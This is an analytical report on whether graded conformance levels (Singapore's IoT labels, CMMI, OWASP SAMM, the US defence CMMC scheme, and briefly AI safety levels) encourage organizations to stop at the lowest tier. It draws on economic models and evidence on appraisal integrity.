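# Do tiered AI safety conformance levels encourage settling at the lowest tier?

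## What graded safety levels are and what settling at the lowest one would look like

Many safety and security standards define several sets of requirements, each more demanding than the one below, called levels or tiers. An organization or product that meets all the requirements up to a given level can claim that level or obtain a certificate for it. That level is then its conformance level. The lowest level that still counts as conforming is the floor.

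The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) is an example of graded levels for internet-connected household devices. A Level 1 device has no universal default password and receives software updates, and its maker has a way to handle vulnerability reports. Level 2 covers all the mandatory requirements of a European standard for such devices. At Level 3, the maker must also show that it builds security into its development process, and a laboratory scans the software for known flaws. At Level 4, the laboratory tries to break into the device.

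Older schemes of this kind include CMMI, which grades how a company develops software, and ASIL, which grades the rigour that a car's electronic functions need. More recently, the AI developer Anthropic has tied its safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of AI companies.

The worry about all of them is that organizations will settle, meaning that they stay at the lowest level when a higher one is feasible and the risk warrants it. A firm that stops at Level 1 has not settled if it has little to protect or could not reach Level 2.

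### Three ways of fixing a level

In most maturity models the organization picks its own level. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model* (2022) has levels from 0 to 3, which a company applies separately to each area of its security work, such as incident response or supplier management. The department advises companies to set a target for each area by weighing the cost of a level against its benefit, and warns that striving for the top level everywhere "may not be optimal". It designed level 1 to be within reach of companies of any size. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, also lets an organization's leadership choose its tier in its cybersecurity framework, and encourages organizations to move up "when needed to address risks or mandates". When an organization chooses its own level, the lowest one reflects low ambition. That may be sensible, but an outsider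 who does not know the organization's risks cannot easily tell.

A demanded level is one that a buyer, regulator or platform makes a condition of doing business. Singapore's scheme is voluntary for most devices, but routers must meet Level 1 to be sold there, as MDDI, the country's digital ministry, explained in January 2026. The maker of a Level 1 router has done everything the regulator required but no more. If that is too little, the fault is primarily in the requirement.

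The third kind of level depends on an assessment of how dangerous the product or function is. The US agency NTIA recommended this approach for AI in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024). It concluded that tiers let obligations grow with a system's risks and capabilities, and cited one commenter's "baseline plus" idea, in which every model meets a common minimum and riskier ones carry extra duties. A low level is right for a low hazard and there is no reason to seek a higher one, so the failure to look for is an assessment that understates the hazard.

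An engineering team can carry out every measure required for a hazard rating and still have the wrong measures if the rating itself is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can happen. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated the hazard "Major", well short of "catastrophic". The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that Boeing's hazard assessments for MCAS relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognize and respond to a failure. According to the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, the "Major" rating depended on the pilot reacting promptly, yet early in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the condition catastrophic.

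Real schemes mix the three. Singapore uses the same label for chosen and demanded levels. An AI developer that writes its own levels and runs the danger tests that trigger them helps both choose and assess its level.

### Two hypotheses

The case for levels, which can be called the climbing hypothesis, starts with firms that are far below a demanding standard. If the only mark on offer requires that standard, such a firm gets no credit for getting halfway, so it has little reason to start. A modest first level brings it into the scheme. By then it has written down its practices and put somebody in charge of them, and the next level gives its managers a list of missing items to budget for. Customers can see which competitors have gone further. The scheme's owner can also raise the lowest level once most firms have passed it, so that practice improves without slipping back. An official of Singapore's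 cyber agency made this case in an interview with Cybersecurity Magazine, saying that manufacturers can "enter at an appropriate level" and have a clear path to improvement from there.

The settling hypothesis starts from the idea that the lowest level changes what counts as enough. Without a standard, a firm unsure how much security it needs has to think about its risks, but once there is one, customers ask whether the firm complies, and a firm at the lowest level can truthfully say yes. A manager who wants to spend more must then argue against a published definition of adequacy, and effort that falls between two levels gets no visible credit. In the economic model in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024), a pass/fail test splits producers into a group that does nothing and a group that produces exactly the pass mark, including those who could have gone well beyond it. More levels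 mean more pass marks, and a new low one gives firms that would have met the demanding standard a respectable way to do less. They may not even do what the lower mark is meant to certify. In *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, Ansink and Klapwijk (2026) consider firms that aim at a cut-off without much real improvement, and judge from other research that this is plausible.

### Three firms and two badges

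Both hypotheses can be right about different firms in the same market. Suppose a Level 1 badge is worth 4 to a firm, in extra sales or easier contracts, and a Level 2 badge is worth 6. Firms A, B and C differ only in what each level costs them. Each firm takes the badge that brings the largest net gain, or none if every badge on offer would lose it money.

| Firm | Cost of Level 1 | Cost of Level 2 | Gain from Level 1 | Gain from Level 2 | If only Level 2 exists | If both exist |
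|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 8 = −2 | Nothing | Level 1 |

With a single pass mark at Level 2, A and B pass and C does nothing. Adding Level 1 leaves A at Level 2, but B drops to Level 1 because Level 2 costs it 3 more and brings in only 2 more. C rises to Level 1.

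Whether that is an improvement depends on how much protection each level provides. Under the single mark, two firms meet Level 2. Under the two-level scheme, one firm meets Level 2 and two meet Level 1, so total protection is higher exactly when Level 1 provides more than half as much as Level 2. The comparison also changes if the scheme's owner starts with a single pass mark at Level 1. All three firms would then have met it, and adding Level 2 would have moved A up and left the other two where they were.

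Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, develop a fuller version for environmental labels. They assume many small firms of two kinds, for which quality is cheap or expensive, and let the label's sponsor decide how strict each tier is. If the sponsor offers a basic tier, it must relax the ambitious one to stop low-cost firms from dropping to the basic one, and each unit of strictness in the basic tier takes one unit off the ambitious tier. An environmental group that wants the most protection will therefore add a basic tier to an ambitious one only if high-cost firms outnumber low-cost firms. When an industry association that maximizes its members' profits offers two tiers, it sets the basic one below the level that would be most profitable for the firms using it, so that they compete less with the firms above. A low basic tier can therefore be a commercial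 decision by whoever writes the standard. *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) finds that, under standard assumptions, simple rules such as pass-fail are optimal, so theory does not favour many tiers by default.

The weak point of the three-firm example is that it treats the value of each badge as fixed. *Fear of rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes lower tiers acquiring a stigma as sellers move down to them. If the value of the Level 1 badge fell below 3 in the example, B would go back to Level 2 but C would drop out, leaving the market as it was under the single pass mark. The value of the upper badge can also change. When Ansink and Klapwijk showed people trash bags with green labels, adding a middle tier to a two-tier label made them more likely to choose the top one. If the value of the Level 2 badge rose above 7, B would return to Level 2, and C would stay at Level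 1 unless the value rose above 9. Increasing the rewards for reaching the upper level may do more good than arguing over whether the lower one should exist.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

The distribution of labels across levels is the easiest evidence to examine, but it is also easy to misread. *Security in the Billions* (Mitchell, Rowley and Sherman, 2022) counted 176 Singapore labels in July 2022, with 148 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2, none at Level 3 and 10 at Level 4. Routers, for which Level 1 was compulsory, accounted for over half of the labels, so much of the concentration at Level 1 reflects what the regulator required. The scheme was also less than two years old, and a scheme taking in many newcomers will look bottom-heavy even if all of them later move up.

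Studies that follow the same organizations over time provide much better evidence, and the best example is from childcare. North Carolina rates childcare programs from one to five stars, and newly licensed programs, except religious ones, start at one. *The Effects of Accountability Incentives in Early Childhood Education* (Bassok, Dee and Latham, 2017) compared programs whose classroom scores fell just below a cut-off with programs that just cleared it. Those just below were 29 percentage points less likely to hold four or more stars, but that gap had almost closed within three years. After five years, they had gained 0.20 points on the seven-point classroom scale relative to the programs that had cleared the cut-off, about a third of a standard deviation.

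This is good evidence that programs climb under certain conditions. The gain was 0.27 where programs had many competitors within five miles, but 0.07 elsewhere, which is indistinguishable from zero. The state also paid more for higher ratings, and in 2007 a three-star program received on average 35% more per subsidized child than a two-star one. The improvement was narrow, as Bassok and colleagues found no change in staff-child ratios or teachers' qualifications. Changing these would have been a harder way for a program that had just missed a higher rating to reach it. They compared only programs inside the scheme, so their study cannot show whether a single pass mark would have done better.

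A third kind of evidence is bunching, where many organizations score just above a cut-off and few score just below it. This suggests that they are aiming at the cut-off. Researchers can detect bunching only if the levels are based on a continuous score, which many security schemes lack. Finding no bunching proves little if organizations cannot control their scores. Bassok and colleagues found none at the childcare cut-off, but outside assessors produced those scores by visiting randomly chosen classrooms, so a program could hardly land on 4.5 deliberately.

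Raising the requirement is probably the clearest test of whether firms have settled at the lowest level. If firms that had stayed at the old minimum for years meet the new one within months, the higher level was feasible all along, and if the risk warranted it, they had settled. If they struggle or leave the market, cost was what kept them at the lower level. Singapore is about to make a similar change. In *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), MDDI called Level 1 insufficient against more sophisticated attacks and announced that routers would need Level 2, with the new rules expected by the end of 2027. Some makers already meet Level 2. Of the ten newest entries on the cyber agency's *CLS Full Product List* in early December 2026, six were at Level 2 and two at Level 4, nearly all of them routers or home Wi-Fi systems. However, five of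 the six came from one brand, and the list doesn't show whether the announcement influenced any of them.

All of these tests are hard to apply to published data, because a register of labels omits everyone who never sought one. In the three-firm example, the register lists two firms under the single pass mark, both at Level 2. After Level 1 is added, it lists three, two of them at Level 1, and the average level falls from 2 to 1.33. Part of that fall comes from C appearing on the register for the first time, but a reader would take all of it as a collapse in standards. The childcare study has the same gap. Of 5,866 programs, Bassok and colleagues had to exclude 844 that had no star rating and 1,865 that had declined the classroom assessment, and the excluded programs had lower ratings than those that stayed in. The number of levels also affects who is missing. *Coarse Grades* argues that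 a broad pass grade draws more producers into a voluntary scheme, because marginal producers benefit from sharing a grade with better ones.

A claimed level can also differ from actual practice. For Singapore's Levels 1 and 2, a laboratory and then the agency review the maker's declaration and supporting documents, but nobody has to test the device. If routers move from Level 1 to Level 2 by 2027, the register will show a change in what makers declare, but only device tests or a fall in infections could confirm that security had changed too. A level can also understate security. The US Department of Energy notes that an organization at level 1 may already be carrying out practices from higher levels, and a firm with excellent security may see no reason to pay for a label that shows it.

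## Software process maturity levels (CMM and CMMI)

In the 1980s the US government wanted a way to judge whether the companies bidding to write its software were likely to deliver. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department of Defense sponsors, developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for this and released the first full version in 1991. The model uses five levels to grade how an organization runs its software projects, rather than the software itself. CMMI, which replaced it in the early 2000s, keeps the five levels and also covers other kinds of work. In 2016 ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, bought the CMMI Institute, which now runs the model. According to ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), defence agencies and their largest suppliers have relied on the model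 or its forerunners since 1987.

*After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) describes the five levels as stages of development. Each level above the first has process areas, such as project planning or peer review, and each area has goals that the organization must meet. The counts below are for the original CMM.

| Level | Name in CMM (CMMI name, if different) | How the organization works | Process areas | Goals |
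|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Projects improvise and depend on a few skilled people | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Repeatable (Managed) | Each project makes plans, tracks its progress and controls changes | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | Defined | All projects adapt one set of organization-wide processes | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | Managed (Quantitatively Managed) | Managers measure the processes and adjust them to meet quality goals | 2 | 6 |
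| 5 | Optimizing | The organization uses the measurements to keep improving its processes | 3 | 9 |

Level 1 requires nothing, so every organization is at least there, and the floor in this model is level 2.

To claim a level, an organization brings in an authorized lead appraiser, whose team examines a sample of its projects. Under the Software Engineering Institute's (2001) method, the team reads documents, interviews staff, checks that the evidence supports each practice and records any gaps. It then decides which goals the organization meets. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) explains that a process area is either satisfied or not, and that the satisfied areas determine the level. An organization that satisfies six of the seven areas for level 3 is still at level 2, and its rating does not show how close it came.

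Jung and Goldenson also tested how consistent the ratings were, using 676 assessments from January 2000 to April 2002. Their measure, Cronbach's alpha, is high when the areas in a group tend to pass or fail together. For N areas with an average correlation r between them, alpha equals Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r), so five areas reach 0.9 when r is about 0.64. Alpha was above 0.9 for every group of areas, the minimum they would accept for scores that inform important decisions. This is reassuring about how the model groups its areas, but all the ratings in one assessment come from the same team, and a second team might still have put the organization at another level.

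### Where organizations end up

The distribution has changed a great deal in twenty years. The table's first column comes from the Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005), the second from the mid-2005 update of that profile, and the third from the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026).

| | End of 2004 (567 organizations) | Mid-2005 (782 organizations) | 2025 (5,120 appraisals) |
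|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1% for levels 1, 2 and 4 together |
| Level 2 | 34.4% | 34.1% | (see level 1) |
| Level 3 | 26.8% | 29.7% | 75% |
| Level 4 | 4.4% | 4.0% | (see level 1) |
| Level 5 | 20.5% | 19.2% | 24% |
| No level given | 9.2% | 9.6% | – |

The first two columns count organizations, each by its most recent appraisal since April 2002, while the third counts appraisals in a single year. This probably matters little, since the 5,120 appraisals in 2025 covered 5,221 organizational units. The change in who takes part matters much more. By mid-2005 the United States accounted for 365 of 868 appraisals and China for 62. In 2025 China had 79.4% of the appraised units, the United States 9.5% and India 6.8%. The 2025 split across levels therefore mostly reflects Chinese software units, and comparing the two dates does not show the same organizations moving up.

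Level 2 has almost disappeared, which is surprising because most appraisals are now of small units, and small units used to be mostly at level 2. In mid-2005, 70.5% of units with 25 or fewer people were at level 2 and only 2.6% were at level 5, compared with 7.5% and 52.8% of units with 1,001 to 2,000 people. Those figures suggested that small units found level 3 too expensive. But in the CMMI Institute's recent figures, 72% of appraisals are of units with 50 people or fewer, and hardly any appraisals end at level 2. The percentages are consistent with either of two explanations: small units could reach level 3 once they had a reason to, or level 3 has become easier to get.

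Failed appraisals have also become very rare. By mid-2005, 42 appraisals had ended at level 1, which gave the organization nothing to advertise. The CMMI Institute calls levels 3 and 5 the "most widely chosen", and the simplest reading is that organizations pick a target level and wait to book the formal appraisal until they expect to reach it. If so, the 2025 figures mainly show which levels organizations think are worth having.

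Level 4 was already unpopular in 2005, and part of the reason may be technical. Jung and Goldenson looked at which process areas went together and found that the level 2 areas formed one group, the level 3 areas another, and the areas for levels 4 and 5 a single third group. An organization that has set up the measurements for level 4 seems to have done much of the work for level 5, so it has little reason to stop at level 4.

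### Do buyers put them there?

A natural explanation for the peak at level 3 is that customers ask for that level. In an October 1999 memo, Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon official in charge of acquisition, made compliance with level 3 "the Department's goal" for contractors writing software for its largest programs. A contractor below level 3 could still get the work, but had to submit a plan and schedule for fixing its deficiencies.

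ISACA's handbook reprints the memo and offers buyers model contract clauses. One requires the supplier to be at level 3 by the time the contract is awarded. Another requires the main contractor to be at level 5 and its subcontractors to be at level 3 or higher. Buyers can change the levels, but those who copy the wording will require level 3 or 5, the two levels at which organizations cluster. However, the handbook dates from 2025 and both clusters were visible twenty years earlier, so these clauses cannot have created them. The clauses may instead reflect the levels suppliers already had.

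Other contracts require the contractor to "maintain or exceed" its existing level. Law Insider's *CMMI Maturity* reproduces this clause, which appears in 88 contracts. It prohibits the contractor from dropping to a lower level but gives it no incentive to reach a higher one.

The demand for maturity levels seems to have come more from individual buyers than from the defence department's leadership. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), an article by Pentagon officials and a defence analyst, reported that many defence programs were asking bidders for maturity levels although no department policy required any level. (CMMC, the later cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors, is a separate system.) It is hard to establish how much business depends on these requests. ISACA gives $378 million for the contracts with CMMI requirements as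 of the 2021–22 federal budget, and $1.7 trillion for the same contracts over their whole life. The second figure is about 4,500 times the first, so one of them must mean something other than what it appears to mean.

The mid-2005 profile allows a rough test, because it separates contractors for government and the military from commercial organizations and from government agencies themselves.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 | No level given |
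|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and military contractors (248) | 30.2% | 36.3% | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Commercial or in-house (496) | 35.1% | 28.4% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Government and military agencies (38) | 47.4% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 39.5% |

If buyers' requirements produce the peak at level 3, contractors should be at that level more often than other organizations, and they were. The agencies, which had no customer to satisfy, fit this explanation even better. Only one of the 38 was at level 3, nearly half were at level 2, and most of the rest had been appraised but reported no level. But 38 is a small number, and contractors led commercial organizations by only eight percentage points.

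Level 5 fits the theory less well, at least if the buyer is the US government. Commercial organizations were more likely than contractors to be at level 5, and 22% of organizations outside the United States were at that level, compared with 15% of American ones. These findings overlap because 405 of the 496 commercial organizations were outside the United States. Some of those may have been selling to foreign customers who could not easily inspect their work, which would have made a top rating worth paying for even if no contract specified it. The profile does not record who their customers were.

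Some more recent evidence suggests that demand drives appraisals. When US appraisals fell in 2025, the CMMI Institute attributed most of the fall to the government shutdown and the disruption of federal contracting. Salesforce's *CMMI Level 3 Appraisal Report* covers its professional services unit for the US public sector, the part of the company most likely to need a rating for government work. Both examples are better evidence of why a unit seeks an appraisal at all than of why it stops at a given level.

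The largest gap in this explanation is China, which has about four-fifths of the units in the present distribution. The CMMI Institute gives no reason for China's share of appraised units. ISACA's *Four New CMMI Adoption Pieces Available for Community* mentions requirements there similar to the American ones, but does not describe them. Government subsidies for certification could also be a cause. That would change the interpretation, because firms might then be at level 3 only because the government paid for them to get there. The CMMI Institute's figures do not show whether requirements or subsidies are responsible.

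Contract requirements are a good explanation for much of the level 3 peak among American contractors, and a plausible but untested one elsewhere. Level 3 is two steps up the scale and one step above the formal floor, so in one sense these organizations have climbed, but it is the floor in practice for a supplier whose customers all ask for it.

### How fast organizations move up

Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey is the best source on what happened after an early appraisal. One to three years later, 77% of respondents whose organizations had started at level 1 said they were still there, as did 79% of those who had started at level 2. Most had tried to move up. Nearly all reported writing an action plan, and over 70% reported changing their processes, at least in pilot projects. But 77% said that improvement had taken longer than they expected, 68% that it had cost more, and 49% that the lack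 of improvement had caused a lot of disillusionment. In 42% of cases, crises and other events had pushed the effort aside.

These organizations were stuck or slow rather than settled. A quarter of the respondents thought the appraisal's recommendations were too ambitious to carry out in a reasonable time, and many wanted more help with how to improve. The organizations that made the most progress had staff whose paid jobs included improvement work and senior managers who monitored it.

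Figures from a decade later look far better. Carnegie Mellon University (2005) compared the first and latest appraisals of 86 organizations that had been reappraised by the end of September 2005. The share at level 1 fell from 19.8% (17 organizations) to 1.2% (one), while the share at level 5 rose from 7.0% (6) to 36.0% (31). These gains came quickly, since the appraisal method had been in use for only three and a half years.

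They were also unusual organizations. Three months earlier, only 74 of the 782 on record had returned for a second appraisal. Ratings did not expire in those years, so an organization had little reason to return unless it expected a better result. The other 90% may have been improving slowly, staying at the same level, or planning to return later. The 86 show only that some organizations could move up quickly.

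When CMMI version 1.2 came into use in 2006, the model's sponsors limited ratings to three years. This stopped companies from settling by meeting the requirements once and advertising the result indefinitely. It also made reappraisals harder to interpret, since a company must now be reappraised just to keep its level. The CMMI Institute speaks of a "self-raising bar" because appraisal teams look for measured improvements in performance at each reappraisal. However, an organization can show those improvements and remain at level 3, so the rising bar does not require it to move up a level.

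Moving beyond level 3 probably also costs more because fewer appraisers are qualified to assess the higher levels. After the Pentagon found that appraisers disagreed about what levels 4 and 5 required, the Software Engineering Institute introduced special training and certification for those who assess them. According to *CMMI Status and Future* (Young, 2012), the institute had 457 certified lead appraisers for software and product development in late 2012, but only 144 were qualified for the two highest levels.

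### Does the rating match the work?

The most obvious way to get an undeservedly high rating is to choose what the appraiser sees. A level belongs to an organizational unit, which may be a whole company or a single division, so a large company can put forward its best division. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that sampling rules had not ensured that the appraised projects represented the unit, and that outsiders often could not tell which part of a large corporation held the rating. Gansler had tried to address this in a 1999 memo that required an evaluation of the business unit that would do the work. In 2025, ISACA was still warning buyers that an unrelated part of the organization may hold the rating.

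This makes the small size of today's units harder to interpret. The CMMI Institute takes it as evidence that small and medium-sized companies can use the model, and many of the units may well be small companies. But a unit of 40 people can also be one part of a company that employs thousands.

A second complaint is that organizations prepare for the appraisal and then go back to their old habits. *Use of CMMI in Acquisition Environments* (Gallagher and Adams, 2006), a Software Engineering Institute tutorial, describes a large defence program with more than ten contractor teams and several million lines of code. Every contractor site was at level 3 or higher. Eighteen months after the contract award, the program office ran its own appraisal of the combined team and found that project plans were missing, incomplete or out of date. People did not understand the program's requirements and could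 not trace them to designs and tests, and nobody had defined the roles of the boards that controlled changes.

Planning, requirements and change control are all level 2 subjects. The sites had ratings for organization-wide processes, but their joint program lacked basics from the level below. This was not an isolated case. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that a review by the Pentagon's contract management agency had confirmed inconsistencies between suppliers' ratings and their programs' performance. Some suppliers did not use the appraised processes on new projects, or were slow to introduce them.

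Gallagher and Adams reply that a level is an estimate, based on a sample of past projects, of how an organization's next project will probably go, and was never meant to describe a particular project. Their program joined many sites with different processes, and rating each site could not show how well they would work together. They add that the program eventually succeeded because the appraisal found its problems early. This is a fair defence of using the model to find faults, but it doesn't help a buyer who wrote "level 3" into a contract expecting level 3 work. They themselves advise buyers to evaluate the processes that bidders propose for the project and then hold the winner to them.

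The sponsors of CMMI changed several rules in response. From version 1.2 of the model, the lead appraiser had to come from outside the organization that sponsored the appraisal, although other team members could still be insiders. The disclosure statement had to list the projects examined and the percentage sampled, and the Software Engineering Institute had to accept a result before anyone could announce it. Organizations also had to apply their standard processes from the start of each project. These changes were sensible, but it was too early to know whether they had "significantly improved" the integrity of appraisals, as Schaeffer and colleagues concluded. They were writing less than a year after the new disclosure statement became mandatory, on behalf of the department that had ordered the changes.

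### Does a higher level mean better software?

Before 1995 most of the evidence came from companies that had chosen to publicize their results. Reported returns in one set of 13 organizations ranged from four to nearly nine times the money spent. Goldenson and Herbsleb pointed out that organizations with successes are more eager to publish, and they designed their survey to reach less successful ones too. They selected 61 appraisals from 1992 and 1993 in the United States and Canada, and sent questionnaires to 167 people who had seen what happened after them. For each appraisal they looked for a project manager, a senior developer and the person in charge of process improvement, so that enthusiasts would not dominate. They got back 138 questionnaires, covering 56 of the appraisals.

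Respondents at higher levels reported better results on nearly every measure. At level 3, 80% called their organization's ability to meet schedules good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Almost two-thirds at level 3 rated product quality as excellent, compared with 8% at level 1. The differences were statistically significant for five of the six measures and narrowly missed significance for the sixth, keeping to budget. Customer satisfaction, however, was lower at level 2 than at level 1.

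These results need caution because the respondents were judging their own organizations and knew their levels. Everyone who reported being at level 3 worked for a government contractor, so the comparison between levels 1 and 3 is partly a comparison between industries. When Goldenson and Herbsleb excluded the contractors, the pattern remained, but only three of the six relationships were then significant. The survey also cannot establish the direction of causation, since a company that already meets its deadlines will find level 3 easier to reach.

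Later studies also report large effects. *Climbing the SEI CMM Makes a Difference on Software Projects* (Rifkin, 2001) estimates that moving from level 1 to level 2 cuts 10 months of development time, 75% of the cost and 75% of the errors for the median business application. If that is even roughly right, an organization would need a strong reason to stay at level 1. However, savings this large may partly reflect other differences between projects at the two levels.

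The CMMI Institute's own figures are the most recent and cover far more organizations, with 83,379 improvement objectives from 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025. The institute reports that organizations achieved 92% of these objectives, including 4% "soon to be achieved". Among those that aimed to reduce defects, defect density fell by an average of 22%, and on-time delivery improved by an average of 9%. Appraisal teams checked the numbers, but each organization chose its own objectives, there is no comparison group, and the averages do not separate level 3 from level 5.

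That last omission makes it hard to tell whether the 75% at level 3 have settled. The 24% at level 5 suggest that a higher level is feasible for some organizations. The evidence that the risk warrants one is much weaker, because the 1995 survey stopped at level 3 and Rifkin's estimate concerns the step from level 1 to level 2. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that some processes might not merit the methods of the highest levels. A company writing payroll software may have good reason to stop at level 3, but the distribution does not separate it from a company writing flight controls that should have gone higher.

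### A maturity model without a required level

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which grades how securely an organization builds software. OWASP presents it as a self-assessment model with no single recipe for every organization. Scores run from 0 (no activity) to 3 (full mastery at scale). An organization gets a separate score for each practice and can average them, whereas under CMMI its weakest area would limit its overall level. SAMM comes closer than CMMI to showing what organizations do when no contract requires a particular level.

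OWASP's *Benchmark Report* gives an average score of 1.44 out of 3. Operations, which includes detecting and responding to incidents, scored highest at 1.81, followed by design at 1.50, implementation at 1.46 and governance at 1.35. Verification, which covers testing and review, scored lowest at 1.12. These results show nothing like CMMI's concentration at level 3. Pivot Point Security (2023) reported that the more than 160 organizations in an earlier survey also rated themselves between 1 and 2 on average.

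The benchmark includes only 30 assessments, mostly of large multinational companies, and OWASP itself thinks the average is too high to be typical. The average rose between the first version, released in June 2024 with 25 assessments, and the larger one released that September. In so small a sample, the five new assessments could have raised the average without any organization improving. An average of 1.44 also does not mean that organizations stop at level 1, because averages can hide variation. Scores of 0, 3 and 3, for example, average 2 despite a complete gap in one practice.

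Outside experts carried out over 80% of the assessments and gave higher scores than teams gave themselves. OWASP had expected the opposite. It suggests that teams treat an outside assessment as an audit and prepare for it, or that they assess themselves first, fix what they find and then invite the experts. OWASP also warns that a team can raise a low score without much real work, for example by quickly designing a training program or updating its policies. In either case, teams prepare for the assessor even where no buyer is known to require a score.

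One of its findings looks more like settling. To reach level 3 for secure builds, an organization must have its systems reject a new version of its software if they detect a known vulnerability. OWASP considers this easy once the security tools are in place, yet many organizations don't do it, probably because replacing one vulnerable component can force changes to many others. SAMM also lets an organization formally accept such a risk and continue, but OWASP found that few use that option either.

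## Cybersecurity levels for US defence contractors (CMMC)

Companies that work for the US military hold a lot of unclassified information that would still help an adversary, such as weapons data and production details. The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that they protect it. Unlike in CMMI, the buyer sets the level for each contract. The office that needs the work judges how sensitive the information is, and the contracting officer writes the matching level into the call for bids. A company must be at that level when it wins the contract.

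GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the three levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | "Controlled" information, which the government must safeguard although it is unclassified | 110 | An accredited assessment company if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor, every three years |
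| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The Defense Department's own assessors, every three years |

At all three levels, the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies.

The step from level 1 to level 2 is by far the largest. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), the proposed rule for the present scheme, calls the level 1 requirements "elementary". Level 2 has more than seven times as many requirements. The department expected level 1 to be enough for most small businesses and level 3 to apply to only about 1% of contractors, so for nearly every firm the question is whether it must meet level 2 or only level 1.

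### Claimed and actual compliance

Only the 24 extra requirements at level 3 were new. Contractors have had to meet the 15 basic requirements since 2016 and the 110 since 2017 at the latest. But the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale with a maximum of 110 and submit the result to the department. Those who scored lower had to write a plan for closing the gaps.

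The few outside checks found noncompliance. According to GAO, the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and, according to CSIS, found all 10 in violation. Ten is a small sample, and a contractor is in violation whether it misses one requirement or fifty. The review therefore suggests that full compliance was rare, but it doesn't show how far a typical contractor fell short.

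Contractors' own opinions support this. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites an October 2025 report by the security company CyberSheath in which only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit. Some of the other 99% may have had good security and poor paperwork, but they had been under the same requirements for eight years.

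Self-assessments can be too generous even when nobody lies. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment companies, had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and reported that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It has an interest in outside assessment, but it was describing its own failing. The staff who carry out a self-assessment usually run the systems too, so every fault they report to their managers may count against them.

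The government can also pursue contractors for false claims. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a post by the security company Hive Systems, lists recent settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a contractor is liable for a false certification even if nobody broke into its systems. These sums are large for a small supplier, but they deter false claims only if someone is likely to discover the falsehood. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed despite such settlements.

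Overstating compliance is a different problem from settling for a low level. A contractor that claimed to meet all 110 requirements but met only 70 had claimed the level the buyer wanted, rather than settling for a lower one.

### Why five levels became three

The first version of CMMC, which the department put into an interim rule in September 2020, had five levels. Levels 2 and 4 were transitional steps towards levels 3 and 5, and the department did not plan to ask for them in contracts. Contractors complained about the scheme's complexity, the number of requirements and the cost of outside assessments. After about 750 public comments and an internal review, the department announced a three-level version in November 2021 that dropped both transitional levels. It made this version final in October 2024.

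If the climbing hypothesis is right, these levels were useful intermediate goals, but a contractor would have had to pay for a certificate that won it no contracts. The department presumably dropped them for that reason, although it was also under pressure to simplify. It did so before enough firms had used the scheme to show whether anyone wanted these levels. CMMI's level 4, which very few organizations hold, is a similar case with far more data.

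CMMC gives some recognition, without a separate level, to a firm that meets more than the 15 requirements of level 1 but not all 110 of level 2. The firm's self-assessment score records its progress, and it may leave certain requirements unfinished at its level 2 assessment if it meets them within 180 days.

### The rollout up to late 2026

The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases.

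| Phase | Planned start | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessments at level 2 | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessments at level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

The Department of Defense suspended CMMC Phase II on 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become widespread. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers also had to remove requirements for outside level 2 assessments and for level 3 from existing contracts and calls for bids. The 110 requirements still apply, but contractors again assess their own compliance, apart from selected government checks.

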